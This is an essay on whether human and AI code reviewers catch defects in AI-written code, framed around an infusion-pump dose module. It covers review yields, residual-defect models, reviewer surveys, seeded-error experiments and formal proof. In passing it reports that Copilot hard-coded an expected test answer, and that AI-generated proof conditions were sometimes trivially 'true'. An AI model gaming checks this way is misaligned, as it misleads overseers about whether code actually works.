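Guidelines for reviewers nearly always recommend going slowly and reading little at a time. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which draws on a book about peer review, reports that defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change, and others that link larger pull requests to less effective review.

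These results don't prove that haste lowers yield. Large changes may have fewer defects per line to begin with, as large modules did in some of the projects described earlier. Porter and colleagues point out that reviewers can also spend longer on code because they keep finding problems in it. And in Shull and Seaman's data, the effect appears only before 1995, when inspections at the recommended page rate found about twice as many defects as other inspections (15.6 against 7.4). Afterwards, the two groups found practically the same number (4.4 against 4.1).

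The better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew how many defects there were. In one that Wagner summarizes, people reading with a checklist found 8.5% of the defects when they read for up to two hours, 17.7% at two to four hours and 20.9% at four to six. Reading for longer than six hours didn't help further. So very short reviews miss defects that longer ones would catch, up to a limit that depends on the material. If a company doubles its output with AI and keeps the same reviewers, they have half as much time for each line.

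### What reviewers mostly find

Most defects that code reviews find wouldn't make the program fail. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters did not affect the program's visible behaviour and concerned how easy the code was to understand or change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same proportion among more than 1,400 changes prompted by open-source reviewers.

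Similarly, only 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a potential defect, according to a study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, cites another study's conclusion that Microsoft's reviews "do not find bugs", where "bugs" means deep logic errors.

Formal inspections produce much the same mix, so the lighter process is probably not the cause. In the Lucent inspections, 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, 60% concerned style or readability, and 22% needed no change. Excluding the issues that needed no change, true defects made up 23%.

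A mix like this also doesn't measure yield. If a module has 4 functional defects and 100 awkward names, a reviewer who finds all 4 defects and 12 of the names has a 75:25 split and a perfect functional yield. Reviews of pump software should count the two kinds separately, because a review with 40 comments may look thorough even if none of them concerns the dose.

### From yields to residual defects

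Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on a program's failure rate, described earlier, needs the number of faults present at release. To estimate it, Bloomfield and Guerra use a barrier model, which treats development as a series of checks that each stop a share of the defects and let the rest through. If programmers inject R defects per KLOC and three checks have yields D₁, D₂ and D₃, the residual density is:

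N = R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × (1 − D₃)

Suppose people inject 50 defects per thousand lines of code. Unit tests remove 50% of the defects that reach them, review removes 60%, and system tests remove 80%. Now suppose an AI injects only 30 defects per thousand lines, but its mistakes are harder for reviewers to see, so review removes only 30%.

| Defects per KLOC | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
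| Injected | 50 | 30 |
| After unit tests | 25 | 15 |
| After review | 10 | 10.5 |
| After system tests | 2 | 2.1 |

The AI makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the delivered code is slightly worse. It would break even if reviewers caught one third of the AI's defects. The company therefore needs to know both the author's error rate and whether its reviewers do as well on AI-written code as on human-written code. Researchers have begun to test how well reviewers do on AI-written code.

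A fall in review yield is easy to overlook. If reviewers of the human-written code found 30% of the defects instead of 60%, the residual density would rise by 75%, from 2 to 3.5. But the system tests would catch most of what the reviewers missed, so the total number of defects found would fall only from 48 to 46.5. Bloomfield and Guerra saw the same effect in their model and advise companies to track the defects found at each stage instead of the total.

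The full model tracks each kind of defect separately, because a check can be good at catching one kind and poor at catching another. Suppose that 5 of the 50 human defects are misread requirements, which the three checks remove at rates of only 10%, 20% and 30%, and that the other 45 are coding errors, which the checks remove at the original rates. This leaves 2.5 misread requirements and 1.8 coding errors, so misread requirements grow from a tenth of the injected defects to more than half of the delivered ones. In the safety-critical project, the model also predicted that requirements faults would dominate the delivered faults.

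The predictions were fairly good for such a simple model. Bloomfield and Guerra used rates from the first project to estimate a 50% chance that a second project at the same company had between 2 and 7 residual faults, and 5 were found in use. Different versions of the model agreed within a factor of about three, which is accurate enough to reject an extravagant claim but not to distinguish 2 defects per KLOC from 2.1.

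### When checks miss the same defects

The multiplication underestimates how many defects remain if those that escape one check also tend to escape the next. This is the same problem as coincident failure in programs. Suppose 25 of the 50 defects are easy to find and 25 are hard.

| | Easy defects removed | Hard defects removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Review | 90% | 30% | 60% |
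| System tests | 100% | 60% | 80% |

No easy defects remain, but 25 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 5.6 hard ones do. This is nearly three times the 2 defects that the simple calculation still gives, because the averages are the same as before.

Different checks can be weak on the same kinds of defects. In an experiment by Basili and Selby that Wagner reports, code readers missed 79% of the defects in how programs handled data, and two kinds of testing missed 72% and 73%. Repeated checks also become less effective. In another experiment, the share of defects found fell from 45% in the first inspection to 37% in the second. Bloomfield and Guerra warn that a novel problem or a project under stress may both increase the number of faults and reduce the share that review finds.

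A company can avoid the error in the table by measuring each check on the defects that actually reach it. Unit tests would leave 5 easy defects and 20 hard ones, and reviewers would find 42% of these instead of 60%. System tests would then find 61% of the remainder instead of 80%. Multiplying with those yields gives the correct answer of 5.6 remaining defects. Yields from a textbook, or from seeded defects that no earlier check has filtered, would make the module appear to have just over a third of the defects it actually has.

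## Whether human reviewers catch the errors in AI-written code

The pump company's next review must find at least 40% of the defects left in the AI's dose module. Careful reviews of human-written code usually find 30% to 60% of the defects, but reviewers may do worse on AI-written code. They might not read it at all, might read it less critically than a colleague's work, or might read it just as closely but find its errors harder to see. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, a company whose staff read every AI-written change could still ship most of the defects.

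### What reviewers know about a human author

Reviewers use what they know about an author to decide how closely to read. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. For human-written code, 78% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, and 73% said the author's familiarity with that part of the program did.

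A reviewer at the pump company might know that a colleague with ten years of experience on alarms has just written their first dose calculation, and so read it slowly. A model has no comparable history. The company can keep a record of the model's errors, but that record may stop being relevant when the supplier releases a new version. Reviewers seem to consider the person who prompted the AI instead, as 58% of the respondents took that person's expertise into account. This expertise is a weaker cue, because an expert can submit AI-written code without having read it.

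Clumsy code can also alert reviewers to errors. A programmer who doesn't fully understand a unit conversion may write it with vague names and a half-finished comment, and a reviewer who notices them will check the conversion. AI-written code is often tidy even where it is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, faulty Java code from GitHub Copilot. Eleven praised its style and readability, and some thought it better than human-written code.

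Some of Copilot's mistakes were easy to see. It gave a lion feathers in a program about zoo animals, and in another task it hard-coded the expected answer to an example. Participants found these errors baffling. If newer models make fewer of these obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will be code that looks right and passes the available tests but doesn't meet the requirements.

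Readability also influences which code change people choose. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to pick the better of two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI models had written all the fixes, which all passed the relevant tests. Participants gave the security of the fix as a reason in 45% of the answers analysed, and in 36% they mentioned how easy the code was to understand, sometimes citing its comments. Preferring readable code is sensible because it is easier to check, but a model can produce clear names and neat comments whether or not the logic is correct.

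Reviewers can also question a human author. If they ask what the pump does when the flow sensor stops responding, a programmer who never considered that case will often hesitate or say so. An AI will usually give a fluent answer, which may be wrong. In *Between the Commits*, about one in eleven of Claude's explanations of existing code was wrong. The person who submitted the AI's code may not know the answer either. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 71% would ask a human author for clarification when checking difficult logic, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI.

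Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers can approve AI-written code in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. An AI-written change can pass its tests without anyone having understood the code. Spinellis infers that reviewers may overestimate their understanding from psychological research showing that people overestimate how well they can explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many defects code reviewers miss.

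### Whether anyone reviews the code

Most AI-written pull requests in open-source projects get no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests from projects that had both.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
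|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by people and AI | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewed only by people | 4% | 6% | 17% |

Whether a pull request gets reviewed seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code, so the 61% is weak evidence that reviewers neglect AI-written code. In projects with both human-written and AI-written pull requests, the human-written ones were slightly more likely to go without review. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the AI-written pull requests had no review.

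People took part in the review of about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones, but review by people alone was much less common for AI-written code. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written code.

Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 1.4 comments on each AI-written pull request they took part in and 2.4 on each human-written one. Even these figures overstate how much they discussed the code, because Duma and colleagues put "looks good to me" and "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism.

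Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less reading, because these data count a change as unreviewed when a maintainer reads it closely but approves it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so AI-written ones may have drawn less discussion because they were simpler. A pump maker's procedures would require a recorded review of every change to the dose code, but the record would show only that a review took place, not how well it was done.

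### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, though they may not act that way in practice. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written ones.

| Survey answer | Human-written code | AI-written code |
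|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Work through difficult logic in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |
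| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Relying less on passing tests makes sense when the AI may have written the tests too. It is harder to explain why more respondents said they would base their approval of AI-written code on their own reasoning about critical cases, yet fewer said they would work through its logic in their heads. They may be running the code to help them reason about it, or they may be describing the review they think they should do.

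Of the respondents who explained why AI-written code was harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. A pump's dose module could have both problems. For example, the AI might use a standard formula correctly without knowing that the hospital stocks the drug at twice the usual concentration.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh about their use of AI assistants. All but one said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

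The first result is less damning than it sounds because it counts every developer to whom this has happened at least once, and nearly all programmers could probably say the same about code from colleagues. The second is more worrying for safety-critical work, because people who can't explain a piece of code can't have checked it properly. Developers who reported reading carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, which is consistent with close reading being helpful, though both measures are self-reported.

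### Experiments on finding the errors

Only experiments with known errors can show how many errors reviewers miss. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one here. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision among them. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

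Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no sign that it changed the effect of complexity. So the distrust that reviewers report in surveys may not lead them to reject more wrong code. But the experiment can't rule out a small effect of the label. It also tests what reviewers do when they believe an AI wrote the code, not whether the errors AIs make are harder to find.

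The result on complexity is more useful to a pump maker. Of the respondents who told Rahman and colleagues why AI-written code was harder to approve, more than a quarter complained of needless complexity, duplication or poor maintainability. If an AI writes a dose function that is more complicated than the task requires, reviewers may accept more of its errors for that reason alone. The company could send such code back to be simplified before review.

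Tang and colleagues used real AI errors, which they produced by writing prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes in three small Java programs: a calculator, the zoo system and a puzzle about finding the path through a grid with the lowest total. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the bugs. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code and didn't tell the other half where it came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it was AI-written.

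Participants who knew fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for those who didn't. The informed group did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported a higher mental workload, as expected if they were looking harder. With only 14 people in each group, the difference in bugs fixed was barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller.

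These success rates are similar to the 30% to 60% for careful reviews of human-written code, but the two aren't directly comparable. Participants had to repair each bug as well as find it, which lowers the rate, but they knew that their task was to validate and repair the code, and they could run the programs and ask Copilot for help. The experiment also included no human-written bugs, so it can't show whether Copilot's were harder to find. One participant suggested that Copilot's were easier to find. This participant reported falling into the same traps again when checking their own code, and said that Copilot approaches a problem from a different angle.

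The two experiments may have found different effects of labels because their tasks differed. Knowing that an AI wrote the code could help someone who has 20 minutes to look for bugs but make little difference to a quick decision on one revision. For ordinary reviews, the study with 385 participants deserves more weight. Labels seem to affect preferences. After each choice, Iannone and colleagues falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes. Some then switched to the fix with the human label, although most didn't take the label into account when they explained their final choice. An earlier eye-tracking study of 37 students, which Rahman and colleagues cite, found that reviewers accepted code with a machine label slightly less often.

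Labelling code as AI-written will matter less as such code becomes normal. At the business software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers who took extra care with every pull request labelled as AI-authored would have had to take extra care with nearly all pull requests.

None of these studies compares how many human-made and AI-made errors reviewers find under the same conditions, and none reports a review yield for AI-written safety-critical code. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether reviewers find a smaller share of AI errors than of human ones, so a pump company shouldn't assume the yields are equal.

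### More code for each reviewer

Even if AI errors are no harder to see, reviewers may miss more of them because they have more code to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to their study of trust, argues that AI reduces the work of producing a change but not the work of reviewing it, so the extra work falls on reviewers.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer roughly doubled while the share that people reviewed fell. That works out to a rise from about 19 to 30 human-reviewed pull requests per developer each month, or about 60%, even though almost a third of all pull requests went through without human review.

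Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. They might have found more problems in the AI-written code, or needed more attempts to get the same problems fixed.

When reviewers have more code to read, they can look more productive because they find more defects, even as their yield, the share of defects they find, falls. Suppose the pump company's reviewers used to read 5,000 lines a month containing 40 defects and found half of them. The company then doubles its output with AI, at the same defect density, and the yield falls to 35% because the reviewers have to read faster. They now find 28 defects a month instead of 20, but the number they miss rises from 20 to 52.

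| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines reviewed per month | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Defects present | 40 | 80 |
| Yield | 50% | 35% |
| Defects found | 20 | 28 |
| Defects missed | 20 | 52 |

A manager who counts only the defects found will see a 40% improvement, although the number missed has more than doubled. Defect density after review has also risen, from 4 to 5.2 per thousand lines.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found policies on AI-written contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required a person to take part. Such a rule makes someone responsible for the change, but it doesn't give that person time to read it. For the dose module, the company could set a maximum reading speed, such as the 125 to 150 lines an hour in Fagan's inspections, and delay the release if reviewers can't finish in time at that speed. It could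 accept faster reviews for the code that dims the display.

### Measuring yield with seeded AI errors

The company has to measure its own yield because published research can't supply it. Waiting for defects to turn up in ordinary reviews takes too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain only two defects, so one miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Seeding the code with known errors provides enough defects to measure the rate.

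The company could proceed as follows:

1. Collect errors made by the model that wrote the dose module. The best ones got past the compiler, the analysis tools and the unit tests before someone found them, because those are the kind that reach reviewers. To get more, the company can have the model rewrite functions for which it already has a trusted version, run both versions on the same inputs and keep the rewrites that give wrong answers.
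2. Collect human errors from the company's old records, and match them to the AI errors by type, severity and size of change.
3. Put the errors into a separate copy of the program that can't reach a product. Mix the faulty changes with sound ones so that reviewers don't expect an error every time. Someone who isn't reviewing keeps the list.
4. Assign the changes to reviewers at random, and allow the usual time and tools. Reviewers should know that the company seeds errors, but not when. Giving every change the same author label keeps the reviewers' opinions of AI out of the comparison.
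5. Count an error as found only if a reviewer's comment identifies it clearly enough for the author to correct it. Record how long each review took and how often reviewers objected to sound code.

If reviewers find 16 of 40 seeded AI errors, they meet the 40% detection rate the company needs, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 26% to 55%. If they find 50 of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%, and the company has reasonable grounds to rely on the review. Comparing detection rates for human and AI errors takes more data. If reviewers find 50 of 100 human errors and 35 of 100 AI errors, the true gap could be as small as 1 percentage point or as large as 28. At 150 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 67 hours to read 200 changes of 50 lines each, not counting the changes without seeded errors.

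These ranges assume that each error is a separate test of the reviewers. Ten errors in one confusing change, or ten found by the same excellent reviewer, provide less information than ten spread across different changes and people. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) had this problem when it compared AI reviewers on defects planted in eight cases. The result could be statistically significant only if the reviewers differed on at least six cases, always in the same direction. The company should therefore spread its seeded errors over many changes and reviewers.

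The company also has to adjust for the mix of errors. Suppose its reviewers find 20% of misread requirements and 60% of other errors, whoever made them. If misread requirements make up 30% of the human errors and 70% of the AI errors, the overall yield is 48% on the programmers' code but only 32% on the AI's module, which is below the 40% target. A test with equal numbers of each type would give a yield of 40% and would not reveal the shortfall. The company should calculate a yield for each type and weight it by how common that type is in the AI's real output.

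Seeding probably overestimates the yield. The company can plant only errors that somebody has already found, which leaves out the subtlest ones, and reviewers who know about the seeding may read more carefully. A new model may make different mistakes, so the company needs to seed new errors and measure again whenever it changes models.

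## Checking with AI reviewers and formal proof

If the pump company's reviewers miss 40% of the defects in the AI's dose module, the company could have a second AI review the code, or require a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. An AI reviewer can read a change in minutes, but it misses some defects, as people do. A proof can rule out some kinds of defect but not others.

### What an AI reviewer does

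An AI reviewer is usually a language model working as an agent. It receives a proposed change and its description, looks through the rest of the program, sometimes runs commands, and then writes comments or gives a verdict. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that reading and searching made up about 75% of such agents' steps during a review, and running code only 8%. Human reviewers work in much the same way.

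A reviewer that gives verdicts has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong code it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct code it rejects. A team needs to know both, because a reviewer that rejects everything never accepts a defect. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 100 changes to the pump's software, 10 of them wrong, with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. It accepts 3 of the wrong changes and rejects the other 7, along with 9 correct ones. Because 9 of its 16 rejections are mistakes, engineers may start to ignore them.

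Some AI reviewers only write comments. For these, researchers measure the review yield on known defects.

### Bugs that people had already found

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks. Each task is a past pull request with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. 98 open-source projects supplied 1,000 of the tasks, and two private codebases at one large company supplied the other 800. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the project merged the change. In the other half, people reported the bug only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that introduced it. The researchers didn't tell the AI agents about the bugs. Three AI models judged whether any of an agent's top five comments identified the bug.

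| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

The best agent cost about $3 and took ten minutes per review. It found 50% more bugs than Claude Opus 4.6, a model only five months older.

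For a pump maker, 64.2% is the more useful figure, because those bugs had already got past the project's own checks. It is higher than the 30% to 60% that careful human reviews usually find, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. CRBugBench includes only bugs that people eventually noticed, so it can't measure how many other bugs the agents missed.

It also doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and nobody checked whether those that didn't match the known bug were right. An agent can find more bugs by commenting more. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive reviews, it wrote over 40% more comments and its detection rate rose by about 5 percentage points.

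Detection fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the wider program or the project. But this difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the gap in detection. A pump's software is also private, and checking a dose calculation may require a sensor manual that the AI doesn't have.

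Most of the bugs that agents missed were in files they had opened. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes they trusted what the author had written about the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description stated what the code should have done. This could be a particular problem with AI-written code, which often comes with fluent comments and descriptions.

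### Patches that had already passed their tests

AI reviewers did worse on plausible-but-wrong code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) collected 90 patches written by AI agents for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to a stricter set of tests, which the researchers checked against written rules and corrected. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. They could run code but couldn't see the stricter tests.

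Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, accepting 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejecting 2 of the 35 correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 43 of the wrong ones, or 78%. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the Django data that Shen and colleagues used, the best reviewer would reduce the share of wrong patches from 16.7% before review to 8.8% of those it accepts.

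The actual rate of false acceptances may be lower, because the stricter tests come from Django's official fixes and may check behaviour that the bug report didn't require. After the reviews, the researchers had a Claude model judge, for each of the 55 wrong patches, whether the report required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. The model found that the report clearly required it for 6 patches and didn't for 32. Another 14 were unclear, and the model didn't assess the other 3. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the six clear cases. Many of its other acceptances may therefore have been reasonable, but six patches are too few to show that it is a good reviewer, and no person checked the model's judgements.

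The reviewers also noticed defects in some of the wrong patches they accepted. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments. If the pump company uses an AI reviewer, an engineer should read its comments on accepted changes too.

### Why the detection rates differ

AI reviewers can look almost perfect on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models checked short Python and Java programs against written requirements and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, but many of those rejected turned out to have real defects, such as failing on very large numbers. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7%.

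| Study | Code under review | Wrong code missed | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs with a written requirement | About 1% | 3.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, best agent | Open-source pull requests with bugs that people found | 28% | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | AI-written patches that had passed their tests | 45–78% | 6–20% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers selected the incorrect code. Farrag's buggy programs fail their tests, while the Django patches had all passed tests that filtered out the errors that were easiest to find. An AI reviewer would also check the dose module after the compiler, static analysis and unit tests, so the remaining errors would be more like those in the Django patches.

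The studies also scored reviewers differently. Yang and colleagues counted a bug as found if one of five comments identified it, while Shen and colleagues counted only rejections. Across all settings in the Shen study, reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches (41%) but described the defect in 257 (52%), whatever their verdict. The 52% figure is closer to the CRBugBench rates, and the doubtful labels could account for some of the remaining gap.

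The company can measure both rates on its own code by giving the AI reviewer the same mix of seeded errors and sound changes as its human reviewers.

### When author and reviewer come from the same family

AI products often review their own pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI had also reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product, such as GitHub Copilot, wrote and reviewed the pull request. The writer and reviewer may still have been different models, since one product can use models from different families.

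Three of the four AI products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those of other products. Most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with many comments. The higher averages aren't evidence that these products reviewed their own code more leniently, but comment counts don't measure how many defects the reviews found.

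None of these studies directly tests whether a model misses more errors in code from its own family, but there are reasons to expect it. Separately written programs from one model tend to fail on the same inputs, so a reviewer from that family might misread a requirement in the same way as the author. Remembering the official fix may also mislead a reviewer. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could often reproduce Django's official fix from the bug report alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches for bugs whose whole fix it could recall may also have been harder to judge.

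Using reviewers from several model families doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change into one. The combined review found 59.8% of bugs within five comments when three different models wrote the reviews, and 60.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all three.

### How an AI review changes the human one

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together find 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. The figure follows from the benchmark's design, in which people had found all the bugs in half of the tasks before merging and none in the other half. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. The calculation assumes that people would still find the same bugs if they could see the AI's comments.

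An experiment with an older model casts doubt on that assumption. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that was presented as AI-generated and listed every planted problem.

The developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, with or without GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already found 42% on average, so those who had its review added very little. If they had found half of what GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%, but they mostly commented on the places it had flagged. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and reported more issues overall (11.8 per review compared with 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including one that converted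 hexadecimal numbers using base 8 instead of 16. Its reviews also saved the developers no time.

Current models would find more than 42%, and developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem. But if reviewers look mainly at the code the AI flags, the final review depends on what the AI finds. Comments about variable names in the pump's display code could draw a reviewer's attention away from a wrong dose limit. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This seems sensible, even though the experiment had just 24 reviews of each kind and most planted problems concerned maintainability.

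Records from real projects also show faster reviews without better ones. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. In many projects, reviews led by AI agents reached decisions faster than purely human ones, but most kinds of review involving AI had more warning signs, such as very large changes. These signs are weak evidence about how many defects the reviews missed. They aren't defects themselves, and one of them, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, occurs automatically when an AI agent reviews every change.

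### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every input, which no review or set of tests can do in practice. Engineers first write a specification in a mathematical language. For the pump, the specification might be that for every drug on the list and every weight from 0.5 to 250 kg, the calculated dose equals the drug's rate times the patient's weight, capped at the drug's maximum. Someone then proves that the program always meets the specification. This proof would be impossible for the earlier code, which used 0.1 mg per kilogram for every drug.

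A proof checker, such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), verifies each step of a proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. An AI could fail a thousand times before it succeeded, and the successful proof would be as trustworthy as an expert's. The AI's error rate affects how much work it takes to get a proof, but not how much confidence the proof provides.

Few programs have such proofs because experts have had to write them by hand, but AI is starting to change that. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, whole lemmas (the intermediate statements that make up a larger proof) and reports that the agent did better than systems built specifically for proving. Shortly before that, according to Wei and colleagues, models could solve about 1 in 161 problems on a benchmark of complete verified programs. They also cite a test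 in which success fell by 92% when proofs had to span several functions, as a proof of the whole dose module would.

### An AI that corrects its code until the proofs pass

Wei and colleagues' own system, FORGE, lets the AI write ordinary Java and uses proof tools to tell it what to correct. It works as follows:

1. People write numbered requirements. The three test cases had between 23 and 81.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Java program in a restricted style that the other tools can analyse.
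3. Software translates the program into mathematical models of its operating modes and the conditions for moving between them.
4. Three tools check the models. Dafny checks conditions that must hold before and after each change of mode. FDR4 checks that the program can't get stuck or run forever without responding. Isabelle proves further properties, including that every mode has a way to continue.
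5. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the AI, which corrects the Java, and the checks run again.

The test cases were controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety system and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. Each took 221 to 618 lines of Java. In these tests, the AI needed the proof tools' feedback to pass every check. All 15 runs with that feedback passed within two or three rounds, while none of 30 programs from a single attempt did. In another 15 runs, the AI saw compiler errors and similar problems but not the proof tools' results, and every final program failed at least one of the three tools.

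The 30 failures don't mean that 30 programs would have misbehaved. Eleven didn't compile, and all ten of the ground-robot programs contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the proof tools. One problem that only Isabelle reported, an empty final mode in the chemical detector, was harmless in the Java program.

Code can also pass every check and still be wrong. FORGE uses the Java code itself to generate the conditions that Dafny checks, so if the AI misread a requirement, the conditions could contain the same mistake. A separate check finds requirements that the AI left out but not ones it implemented incorrectly. In early versions, some of the generated conditions were "true", which every program satisfies, so Wei and colleagues added an audit to catch such empty proofs. They also haven't proved that the Dafny models are equivalent to the Java code. They regard the results as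 evidence for an engineer to review, not as proof that the software is safe.

### Defects in verified software

Software that people have formally verified can still have bugs in the parts the proof doesn't cover. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and none of the known ones were in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, which writes out the processor's instructions and has no proof.

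Some errors were in the assumptions of CompCert's proof. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes two instructions that overwrote registers, the small stores of data inside a processor. The proof assumed that these instructions did not change those registers, so its reasoning was valid but applied to a processor that behaved slightly differently from the real one.

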